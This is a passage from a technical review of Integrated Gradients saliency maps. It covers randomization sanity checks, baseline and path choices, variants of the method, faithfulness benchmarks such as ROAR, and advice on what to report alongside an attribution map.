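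Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the test. To separate the two influences, they compare the random network with networks trained on several tasks that could include the same image:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is the random network, and the probability is the chance that an image like $x$ comes from task $t$. The original test uses only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

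They then built tasks in which a trained network should respond to something that a random one wouldn't single out:

- In the simplest task, half of the MNIST images lost their lower half, and the network had to detect whether the digit was complete.
- In another, some MNIST images gained a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and a second learned to identify the added shape, each with 99% accuracy.
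- For natural images, they placed two small photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon. Only photographs from one group of five classes determined the label. A pretrained ResNet-18, fine-tuned on such pairs, reached an accuracy of about 77%.

They tested only the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, and compared the maps by eye. In the tasks with several objects, both methods highlighted the object that determined the label, while the random network's maps also covered the other object. Guided Backpropagation also gave clearly different maps for the random network and the network that detected incomplete digits, so it passes by this standard even though it fails the original test.

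The experiments show that a method can look insensitive on one task and sensitive on another. They are less reassuring for someone who has to explain a particular network on a particular kind of image. If a random network and a trained network produce the same map for such an image, that person can't use the map to tell the networks apart, even if it is correct for both.

The objection also depends on the gradient. It explains why a random network might respond to the digit, but IG would show the digit's outline even if the gradients were pure noise, because the black background scores zero. Task dependence therefore weakens the claim that a method ignores the model more than it weakens the claim that the input dominates IG.

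Pairs of photographs would be a good way to test IG itself. If two objects are equally bright, the input difference gives neither an advantage, so any difference between their scores must come from the gradient. Swapping which object determines the label would show how much of the map depends on the network's training. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues used a related design, and IG did poorly in it.

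### Two repaired versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two modifications that address the problems of noise and layer order. The paper shares two authors with the critique by Binder and colleagues.

The first modification, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomization test), reduces the noise in the maps before comparing them. For both the trained and the randomized network, it averages the maps computed from 50 copies of the image, each with random noise added. It also starts the randomization at the input instead of the output, which destroys the trained features that cascading randomization leaves in place.

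On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the averaging strongly increased the SSIM of gradient-based methods, so part of their earlier success came from noise. Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank by only roughly a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Hedström and colleagues found that the results changed little with more than 50 copies, so averaging more copies would probably not have narrowed the gap much further.

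Their second modification, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is low if most scores fall into one bin and high if they spread evenly over many. The result is the relative increase in entropy after all the weights become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $\xi(e)$ is the entropy of the original map and $\xi(\hat e)$ that of the map for the random network. Suppose a trained network's scores fall into four bins in the proportions 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and a random network's scores fall evenly into all four. The entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.39, an increase of 47%. Hedström and colleagues expect an increase for a faithful method because a random network's output contains less information.

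A map that depended only on the input would score exactly zero, so this version can detect a complete failure to use the model. It can't measure how much the input dominates, because the histogram ignores where the scores are, so shuffling a map's pixels would leave the result unchanged. A bird could be plainly visible in both the trained and the random network's maps while the entropy increased because the trained network's gradients were concentrated on fewer pixels.

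Neither version varies the input difference while holding the gradient fixed, so neither replaces the comparison of IG with and without its multiplier.

### How researchers use the test in 2026

The randomization test is still widely used, often in its original form. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a typical example, randomizes its model from the deepest layers to the shallowest and compares the maps by absolute rank correlation, with Pearson's correlation as a second measure. It takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test doesn't support that conclusion, since noise would produce low similarity too.

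*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) also used cascading randomization and absolute values. It accepts that maps which keep their structure fail the test, even when its own measure shows that the calculation behind them has changed. It offers this measure to complement the test rather than replace it.

Sarpong and Commey recommend running the test for any image attribution method. They describe it as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be useless for the task. Binder and colleagues take a similar position and would keep the test only to check whether an effect is present.

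Researchers still disagree about whether IG passes. The survey by Sarpong and Commey lists IG and gradient-times-input as passing both the weight-randomization test and the shuffled-label test, citing Adebayo and colleagues. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite the same study to say that IG fails on images. Both readings have support in the data, because the signed correlation collapsed while the absolute maps still showed the photograph. The survey's reporting checklist would make such disagreements easier to resolve, since it includes whether the displayed scores are signed or absolute and how the method behaved under randomization.

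## How do the baseline and the path change the input factor?

The input difference is the image minus a chosen baseline, so it depends on both of them but not on the network. Changing the baseline changes the pattern of differences, including which pixels must receive zero attribution.

### One row of pixels, three baselines

This example uses a row of five grey pixels and a linear model with random weights. The model's gradient is the same everywhere, so changing the baseline changes only the input difference. The grey baseline is the row's mean brightness, 0.4.

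| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Random weight | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Difference from black | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| IG score, black baseline | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Difference from white | −1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| IG score, white baseline | −1 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Difference from mean grey | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
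| IG score, grey baseline | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The black baseline gives the first pixel a score of zero. The white baseline does the same for the last pixel, and the grey baseline for the two pixels of average brightness. Pixel 5 has the highest score with a black baseline and a score of zero with a white one.

A deep network with random weights should behave similarly if its gradients resemble noise. Changing the baseline from black to white should then turn its absolute map from a grainy copy of the photograph into a grainy negative. With a grey baseline, both the darkest and the brightest areas should stand out. These are predictions, as no published experiment appears to have compared a randomized network's maps under several baselines.

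The closest evidence comes from Clark and colleagues, who reversed the colour code and so in effect changed the zero baseline from black to white. In networks that had seen watermarks during training, the effect of a bright watermark on the IG scores also reversed. But each colour code had its own trained networks, so the networks differed as well as the baseline.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied IG outside image classification, to the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables. The baseline was the system's mean state. All three variables had low scores around the centre of the attractor, the region in which the system moves. This fits the prediction if those states are close to the mean, but any method that explains a change from the baseline should also give low scores there.

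### Pixels of the baseline's colour

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that with a black baseline, IG doesn't highlight the black parts of a killer whale in a photograph. With a baseline of another colour, pixels of that colour lose their scores instead, even if they belong to the main object.

Sundararajan and colleagues knew when they introduced IG that a feature equal to its baseline value gets zero attribution. The baseline is supposed to represent missing information, and a missing feature shouldn't get credit. But with a black baseline, black pixels in a photograph also get no credit, even though they aren't missing.

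In another example from the article, a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a level of 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zero, blood sugar gets a score of 0. Sarpong and Commey write that the zero baseline conflates "important to the model" with "not equal to zero".

Another of the article's experiments uses digits whose top left corner reveals the class. The corner is black for a 0, white for a 9 and grey for the digits between. The network relies heavily on this clue, but IG with a black baseline would give the corner a score of zero in every image of a 0. When the experiment used training images as baselines instead, the attribution maps highlighted the corner.

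It also discusses several other baselines, each of which changes the input factor in its own way:

- The maximum-distance baseline replaces each pixel with black or white, whichever is further away. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the size of the difference is always between 0.5 and 1. No pixel has to score zero, and the input factor can vary by at most a factor of two. The article's objection is that this baseline contains a lot of information about the image, so it no longer represents missing information.
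- A blurred copy of the image makes the difference small in uniform areas and large at edges and in fine texture. The input factor then works much like an edge detector, and a random network's map should show edges for that reason alone.
- A single image of random noise forces a pixel's score towards zero wherever the noise happens to match the photograph, which can leave speckles in the map.

The article compared baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measuring how far the network's output fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. This may be because the input difference from a blurred baseline is the amount that blurring changes each pixel. A baseline can therefore do well because it resembles the test's replacement values, even if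 it explains the network no better.

### When the score splits into two factors

IG follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but other paths are possible. If $\gamma(\alpha)$ is the point that the path has reached at $\alpha$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\;\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

The second term is the speed at which the feature changes. On a straight line this speed is constant at $x_i - x'_i$, so it comes out of the integral and leaves the plain average of the gradient. On a curved path the speed varies, so it must stay inside the integral.

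The input difference still matters on such a path, because each feature's changes along the path must add up to its input difference. If a feature moves only towards its final value, its score equals the input difference times a weighted average of its gradient, with the most weight where the feature moves fastest. These weights can differ from feature to feature, whereas IG uses the same weights for every feature.

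Even this split fails if a feature leaves its baseline value and later returns to it, because the feature can then get a nonzero score although its input difference is zero. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(0, 1)$, the straight line keeps $x_1$ at 0, and both features score 0. Another path could raise $x_1$ to 1, then raise $x_2$ to 1, and finally return $x_1$ to 0. The second step raises the output by 1 and the third lowers it by 1, so $x_2$ scores 1 and $x_1$ scores −1.

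*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three paths on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18. The table shows DiffID, a faithfulness score based on inserting and deleting pixels, where higher is better.

| Method | Black baseline | Mean colour | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

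IG's score almost doubles between the black and the blurred baseline. The paper says this is consistent with a straight-line path that puts "all of the burden" on the difference between baseline and input. But each pixel changes by the same total amount on all three paths. A new baseline changes both the input difference and the images at which IG takes its gradients, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

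### Guided IG keeps the difference

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan et al., 2021) introduces a path that depends on the network's gradients. Along IG's straight line, gradients can be large even where the output hardly changes, which gives irrelevant pixels noisy scores. The guided method moves only some of the pixels at each step, typically the 10% with the smallest gradients among those that haven't reached their final values.

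In Guided IG, each pixel either changes at a rate proportional to $x_i - x'_i$ or stays fixed, so the input difference still factors out of the integral. The gradient factor differs from IG's because it covers only the parts of the path where the pixel changes. A pixel that equals its baseline value never changes, so Guided IG gives it zero attribution, as IG does.

For example, let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 + x_1$, with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 1)$. IG gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and $x_2$ a score of 0.5. At the baseline, the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so Guided IG moves $x_2$ first, which doesn't change the output because $x_1$ is still 0. It then moves $x_1$ with a gradient of 2, so $x_1$ scores 2 and $x_2$ scores 0. Both input differences are 1 under either method, so the scores differ only because of the path.

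### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients, which *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* presents as a remedy for colour blindness, averages IG scores over many baselines, such as images from the training set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\!\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The product is now inside the average, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. With $d$ for the input difference and $g$ for the gradient,

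$$\mathbb{E}[d\,g] = \mathbb{E}[d]\;\mathbb{E}[g] + \mathrm{Cov}(d, g).$$

For a linear model, the gradient is constant and the covariance is zero, so the score is the weight times the difference between the input and the average baseline. If the baselines are uniform noise between 0 and 1, averaging over them gives the same scores as using a single mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels still score zero.

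Averaging over baselines can help when the gradient varies. For $F(x) = x^2$ and $x = 0.5$, IG with a baseline of 0.5 gives a score of 0. Expected gradients with baselines drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 gives $0.25 - 0.33 = -0.08$, even though the average input difference is also zero.

Under the noise model, if a random network's gradients for different baselines are unrelated, the typical size of a score is proportional to the root mean square of the pixel's distances from the baselines. For uniform-noise baselines, this is 0.58 for a black or white pixel and 0.29 for a mid-grey one, so the input would still affect the map, but would change the typical size of a score by at most a factor of two.

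The Gaussian baseline adds random noise to the image itself, so its average difference from the image is zero. Every pixel therefore scores zero in a linear model, and only the covariance contributes to the scores in other models. In practice, the article limits the noisy values to the valid pixel range, which makes the average difference nonzero for very dark and very bright pixels.

The article's only comparison between a trained and a random network uses expected gradients. The two maps look the same by design, because the MNIST images were altered so that noise scattered across each one revealed its class. This result is a reason not to read too much into the randomization test, but it doesn't show how the choice of baseline affects a random network's map.

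*FRInGe* (2026) describes other ways to average over baselines, including sets chosen to approximate Shapley values and, in particle physics, samples of background events. These methods also have no single input difference to multiply by.

### Path-Sampled IG reweights only the gradients

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, also average over baselines, but take them all from the line between the original baseline and the input. If $G(\alpha)$ is the probability that a sampled baseline lies before the point $\alpha$, their theorem 3.2 states that the score equals

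$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The multiplier is the same as in IG. A baseline at a fraction $s$ of the way leaves only $1 - s$ of the input difference, but averaging the gradient over the remaining segment divides by its length, $1 - s$, so the two factors cancel. The gradient at $\alpha$ counts once for every baseline that lies before it, so its weight is $G(\alpha)$.

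With evenly spread baselines, $G(\alpha) = \alpha$, so gradients near the original baseline get the least weight. In a linear model, every score is half its IG value, so the map's pattern is the same. The scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output at the sampled baselines, instead of the full change in output.

Kamalov and colleagues show that this version reduces the variance from noisy gradients to a third, and they confirm it on three functions of three variables. For a linear function, however, the scores fall by half while the noise's standard deviation falls only to 58% of its original value, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the scores. Saturation also lowers the score. In the earlier example where the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, IG gives a score of 1, but Path-Sampled IG gives 0.25 because the gradient is nonzero only in the first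 half of the path.

### Entropy-regularized IG removes the multiplier

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, make a more fundamental change. At each step along the path, their method takes the change in the network's output, $df$, and divides it among the pixels according to their squared gradients:

$$\int \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}\; df$$

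The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the method spreads credit across pixels. The input differences still help determine the change in output, $df$, but all pixels share $df$, so no pixel has its own multiplier. A related method, IDGI, also divides $df$ among the pixels, in proportion to their squared gradients.

Both methods can give a nonzero score to a pixel that has the same colour as the baseline. For example, suppose that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(0, 1)$. IG gives all the credit to $x_2$, the only feature that differs from the baseline. The other two methods split the credit equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$ because the gradients are equal.

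The entropy-regularized version also gives credit to features the network ignores. If $f = x_2$ and $\tau = 3$, the value Myana and colleagues recommend, the exponentials are 1 for $x_1$ and 1.40 for $x_2$, so the irrelevant $x_1$ receives 42% of the change in output. Removing the multiplier fixes the colour blindness but also removes the guarantee that an unused feature scores zero.

Myana and colleagues tested their method with twelve baselines on two networks. Black, white, mean, median and random single-colour images gave similar results. Most faithfulness and accuracy measures stayed within 4% of the group's average, and the attribution maps' overlap with the object stayed within 8.4%. Noise baselines were less predictable. Gaussian noise cut the overlap from 0.132 to 0.032 on EVA-02, a vision transformer, but hardly changed it on ResNet-101.

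The baseline's colour had little effect, as one would expect from a method without a separate multiplier for each pixel. But the study didn't run ordinary IG with the same twelve baselines, so other features of the method, such as spreading credit evenly, could also explain the result.

### Recent proposals for choosing a baseline

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) allow any image as a baseline, provided that the user reads the scores as an explanation of the difference between two inputs. Their default baseline is an all-black image, which makes the input difference equal to the input image.

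They reject the original advice to look for a baseline with an output near zero. In their experiments, DETR, a network that finds objects in images, produced bounding boxes and class scores even for a black image. They judge an explanation by how closely its attributions add up to the change in output, a standard that IG meets even for random networks.

The method can also start from a hidden layer. It runs both the image and the baseline through the earlier layers and multiplies the gradient by the difference between the resulting activations. This difference depends on the network's weights, so randomizing the earlier layers would change both factors.

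*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token's embedding as its baseline. The model learned to fill in masked words during training, so this embedding represents missing information in a way that a vector of zeros doesn't. Both ends of the path are learned embeddings, so the input difference depends on the model. The input difference probably matters less here than in images, because a word's score is a sum over its whole embedding.

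The blind spot can also appear inside a network. *LIG* (2026) traces how tokens influence one another within a transformer layer. If a token serves as its own baseline, its input difference is zero, and so is its measured influence on itself. *LIG* replaces that zero with the token's score from a zero baseline, which gives a different input difference. It rescales the score by the ratio of the other tokens' totals under the two baselines. If the other tokens' scores total 4 with the zero baseline and 2 with the token as baseline, a self-score of 3 becomes 1.5.

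## Is it a fault if the input difference weighs heavily?

Several of the methods above weaken or remove the input difference. That improves an explanation only if the input difference doesn't belong in it, and researchers disagree about whether it does. The disagreement is mostly about what an attribution map is for.

### The case for the multiplier

IG's defenders point out that it measures how much each feature contributed to the change in output between the baseline and the input. That contribution depends on how strongly the model responds to the feature and how far the feature moved from its baseline value. In a linear model, it is exactly the weight times the input difference. If a pixel scores highly mainly because it is bright, its brightness did contribute that much to the change in output.

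Methods that don't use gradients can lead to the same product. SHAP replaces features with baseline values in different combinations and averages the resulting changes in output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out that SHAP and IG give identical scores for a linear model. Because this agreement follows from the algebra, the paper uses it only to check its code. But the agreement also means that IG isn't the only method whose scores include the input difference.

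Multiplying by the input difference is what some people need. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses IG to explain why two runs of a forecasting system gave different results, for example in bank stress tests. The first run's inputs serve as the baseline, and IG divides the gap between the forecasts among the inputs that changed. An input that stayed the same gets zero attribution, however sensitive the forecast is to it, which an analyst who has to account for the gap would want.

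Dropping the multiplier also loses completeness, and rescaling the averaged gradients doesn't restore it in a useful way. In the earlier example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_2$, the averaged gradients are 4 and 3, while the output rises by 17.5. Multiplying both by 2.5 makes them add up to 17.5 but gives $x_2$ a score of 7.5. Setting $x_2$ back to zero lowers the output by only 1.5, the same as its IG score. If the features have different units, such as degrees and percentages, their gradients can't be added meaningfully.

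Sundararajan and colleagues also defend the input factor with a theorem from research on cost sharing. They list four requirements for attribution scores:

- The scores depend only on the function that the network computes.
- A feature that the network ignores scores zero.
- The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of the networks' scores.
- The scores are complete.

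According to the theorem, only methods that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input meet all four requirements. If features move only towards their final values along that path, a feature that already equals its baseline value never moves, so it must score zero. A method that removes the input difference therefore violates at least one requirement. IG without the multiplier does not satisfy completeness, and entropy-regularized IG does not guarantee a zero score for ignored features.

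How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Sundararajan and colleagues say completeness is clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. They make a weaker claim for networks used only to pick a label, as many image classifiers are.

### The case against it

Critics are concerned with debugging, where a developer needs a map that changes when the model changes. The input difference is the same for every model, so the more it determines the visible pattern, the less the developer learns about the model from the map.

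People who use the map to judge a prediction face a related risk. A doctor who sees a lesion outlined in the attribution map of a scan may conclude that the network based its diagnosis on the lesion, even though a network that had learned nothing might produce the same outline.

The display can make this worse. Sundararajan and colleagues drew their maps by summing each pixel's scores over the colour channels and scaling the photograph's pixels by the result. With a black baseline, the picture's brightness therefore affects the map twice. If two grey pixels have the same averaged gradient and one is half as bright, the dimmer one gets half the score and appears a quarter as bright in the map.

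IG may calculate contributions correctly even if a map of them isn't useful for debugging, so the criticism and the defence can both be right. But the original paper recommends IG for debugging networks and informing doctors, so it isn't enough to reply that IG only measures contributions.

### Two linear models and a black pixel

A small example shows where each argument holds. Two linear models receive the same row of five pixels, and the baseline is black.

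| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | |
| Weight in model A | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | |
| IG score for model A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weight in model B | −2 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 | |
| IG score for model B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.45 | −0.6 | −1 | −1.05 |

The absolute maps both rank the pixels from darkest to brightest, so their rank correlation is 1. The signed maps have a rank correlation of −0.9, and their sums have opposite signs. A developer could easily use the signed scores to tell the models apart, but might mistake one for the other on an absolute heatmap.

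The absolute maps are still accurate, because pixel 5 made the largest contribution in both models, though in opposite directions. The maps would look different from each other if the weights differed more in size. For example, if model B gave pixel 5 a weight of zero, that pixel would disappear from its map.

Pixel 1 has the largest weight in both models, but its score is zero because it is black, like the baseline, and so contributed nothing to either output. If its brightness rose to 0.5, model A's output would double from 1.5 to 3. The zero score is right for explaining the output of 1.5, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which pixels could change that output, because a pixel that the model ignores would also score zero.

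The plain gradient and IG also differ in real networks. In the Lorenz-63 forecasts from *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, the plain gradient is largest near the centre of the attractor, where a small push can send the system from one lobe to the other, but IG gives low scores there.

To check whether either result was an error, the researchers calculated sensitivity and contributions relative to the mean state from the system's equations, without using the network. The gradient maps agreed best with the calculated sensitivity, and the IG maps agreed best with the calculated contributions. The methods were therefore measuring different properties of the system.

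The plain gradient's group and the group that includes gradient-times-input again differed more clearly when the scores kept their signs. Over 500 states, the correlation between the two groups was between −0.08 and 0.02 with signed scores, and as high as 0.35 with absolute scores.

### Does multiplying make the scores more faithful?

Faithfulness tests compare the scores with how the output changes when we change the input, and the result depends on the kind of change. If we set one pixel at a time to black in model A, the output falls by exactly that pixel's IG score, so the drops have a correlation of 1 with the IG scores but only 0.17 with the weights. If we instead change each pixel by the same small amount, the effects have a correlation of 1 with the weights and 0.17 with the IG scores.

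*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proves a more general result about removing features at the last, linear layer of an image classifier. Gradient-times-input, IG and occlusion scores all have a correlation of 1 with the effects of setting features to zero. Multiplying by the input difference therefore has a built-in advantage when the model is linear and the test resets features to IG's own baseline. The theorem doesn't establish how well it works on the pixels of a deep network.

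Removing pixels from a photograph also creates an image unlike those in the training data, and that alone may change the output. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve this with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They used each attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If a method finds the important pixels, the new networks should be less accurate.

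Removing 90% of the pixels at random cut ImageNet accuracy to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.5% with it. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images being unlike those the model was trained on.

The study included two controls that ignore the model: a random ranking and the Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. It used a black baseline for IG and averaged each result over five ResNet-50 networks. The table shows accuracy (in %) after removing 90% of the pixels, so lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method.

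| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Sobel filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| IG | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Gradient, squared and averaged over noisy copies | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| IG, squared and averaged over noisy copies | 29.4 | 27.8 | 14.9 |

Removing the pixels that IG ranked highest did less damage than removing pixels at random. IG also did worse than the plain gradient at all five removal levels on all three datasets.

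Either the multiplier or the averaging along a path could be responsible. Hooker and colleagues tested neither gradient-times-input nor IG without the multiplier, so their results can't separate the two.

The ranking also ran from the most positive score to the most negative, so pixels with strong evidence against the class were removed last, as if they were unimportant. When the team squared the scores before ranking them, which gives the same order as absolute values, both the gradient and IG did slightly better than random. Signs help readers tell models apart, but ranking by size worked better in this test.

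ROAR has another weakness that could affect IG in particular. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. Suppose a map copies a white digit on a black background. Removing its highest-scoring pixels turns the digit grey, and a new network can still read it. Accuracy would stay high even if the original network had relied on those pixels. ROAR may therefore underrate maps that follow the shape of the object.

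*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) comes closer to isolating the multiplier's effect. It ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and IG. Removing the pixels that any of the three ranked highest left the main object visible. On the same dataset, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels chosen by IG were removed. Multiplying by the input didn't make the gradient perform well on these images, which is consistent with the poor results of all three methods in the occlusion test by Binder and colleagues.

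More recent evidence is more favorable to IG, but it concerns the gradient rather than the input difference. *GNN-VIEW* progressively replaced individual values among a weather model's roughly 4.8 million inputs with their training averages. Replacing them in order of their IG scores changed the forecast more than replacing them by input size or at random, and gradient-times-input also did well. The test excluded one value that the model copies directly into its output, because any method that ranked it first would have looked good.

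These results show that the gradient adds useful information to the input difference. They don't show whether the input difference adds useful information to the gradient, because the study didn't include the plain gradient. A fair test would compare IG with and without the input-difference multiplier while removing the same features in the same way. No published study appears to have done this for a large image classifier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues report infidelity scores for both versions, but they tested each version with different changes to the input, so the scores aren't a fair comparison.

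### Is the averaged gradient a safer guide?

Removing the multiplier keeps the photograph from being multiplied into the map, and it may also make the scores more stable. Kokhlikyan and colleagues changed their inputs slightly and measured the largest resulting change in the scores. For the BERT text classifier, this change averaged 0.330 with the multiplier and 0.035 without it. For the Inception image classifier, the averages were much closer, at 0.289 with it and 0.262 without it. The difference may be larger for BERT because the numbers in an embedding are often small, so even a slight change is a large fraction of the input difference.

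But gradients have problems too. A classifier usually computes one number per class, called a logit, and then uses the softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that we can therefore add any one function of the image to every logit without changing the probabilities. Doing so changes the gradients of the logits and can give them almost any pattern.

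For example, suppose a network has logits $2x_1$ for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and a second network adds $10x_2$ to both. For the image $(1, 1)$, each network gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. The gradient of the cat logit is $(2, 0)$ in the first network and $(2, 10)$ in the second. In the second network, $x_2$ therefore looks five times as important as $x_1$, even though it has no effect on the classification. With a black baseline, full IG gives the same numbers, so neither version of IG avoids the problem if the user explains the logit.

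Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the gradients of trained networks look meaningful because the logits also contain an implicit model of what images in each class look like, which the gradients reflect. When they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 to bring its implicit model closer to the real images, the gradients became more structured and did better as explanations. Pushing the implicit model further from the images had the opposite effect. A gradient map that clearly shows a bird may therefore reflect what the network treats as a typical bird, rather than why it chose "bird" over other classes.

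Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, recommend explaining the probability instead. If $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $z_i$ are the logits, we can write its gradient for a feature $x$ as

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i p_i\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\right).$$

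The bracket is the gradient of the chosen class's logit minus the average logit gradient over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Adding the same function to every logit changes both terms by the same amount, so the added function's gradient cancels. In the example, IG applied to the probability gives $x_1$ a score of 0.38 and $x_2$ a score of 0 for both networks.

The drawback of probabilities is that they saturate when a network is almost certain. IG deals with this by averaging gradients along the path, so Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities for IG in particular. Sundararajan and colleagues defined IG for outputs between 0 and 1, but Sarpong and Commey's survey uses the logit as a classifier's output.

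Using probabilities doesn't make gradients fully reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret note that two networks with almost the same loss, a measure of error calculated from the probabilities, can have very different loss gradients. IG can have the same problem. Suppose we add $0.01 \sin(1000(x_1 - x_2))$ to a network's output, which changes it by at most 0.01. The two features are equal everywhere on the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, so the extra gradient there is always 10 for $x_1$ and −10 for $x_2$. Averaging doesn't remove these values, and checking completeness doesn't reveal them because they cancel in the sum. Trained networks are unlikely to be this extreme, but the averaged gradient only describes how a network responds along one line of inputs.

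### What to show with an IG map

A reader can't tell from a single heatmap which factor produced its pattern. The following steps help. Some are published advice, and others are inferences from the experiments.

- Show signed scores. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that losing the signs can distort an explanation, and the survey's checklist asks authors to state whether they kept them. Making the signed map the default is an inference.
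- Report the sum of the scores next to the actual change in output. Checking that they match is published advice, and *GNN-VIEW* illustrates why it matters. With only four steps, IG recovered 96% of the change for a typical high-error forecast, but the gap sometimes exceeded 5%, so the paper suggests eight steps on faster hardware. Printing the sum beside every map, to restore the scale that a rescaled picture hides, is an inference.
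- Show the map with and without the multiplier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend this explicitly, so that users can see how much structure the multiplier adds.
- Show the input difference alone. This is an inference from studies that use the input as a control. Hooker and colleagues make a similar point about evaluation when they argue that any attribution method should beat rankings that ignore the model.
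- Show maps from randomized models. Sarpong and Commey recommend the randomization test for image attributions, but including its maps in an ordinary explanation is an inference. Several random models are better than one. *GNN-VIEW* used five and found that the trained model's maps resembled the random models' maps less than those resembled one another, which is a sign that training had changed the explanation.
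- State the baseline and whether the scores explain a logit or a probability. Sarpong and Commey argue that a heatmap needs its assumptions reported with it, and the choice between logits and probabilities can change which features seem to matter.

These maps are most useful side by side. If a bird's outline appears in the full IG map, the input difference and the random models' maps, but not in the averaged gradient, the outline is no evidence that the network learned to recognize birds. The signs of the attributions may still be evidence of that. If the outline appears in the trained model's averaged gradient but not in the random models' averaged gradients, it depends on training, though it may still reflect what the network treats as a typical bird.
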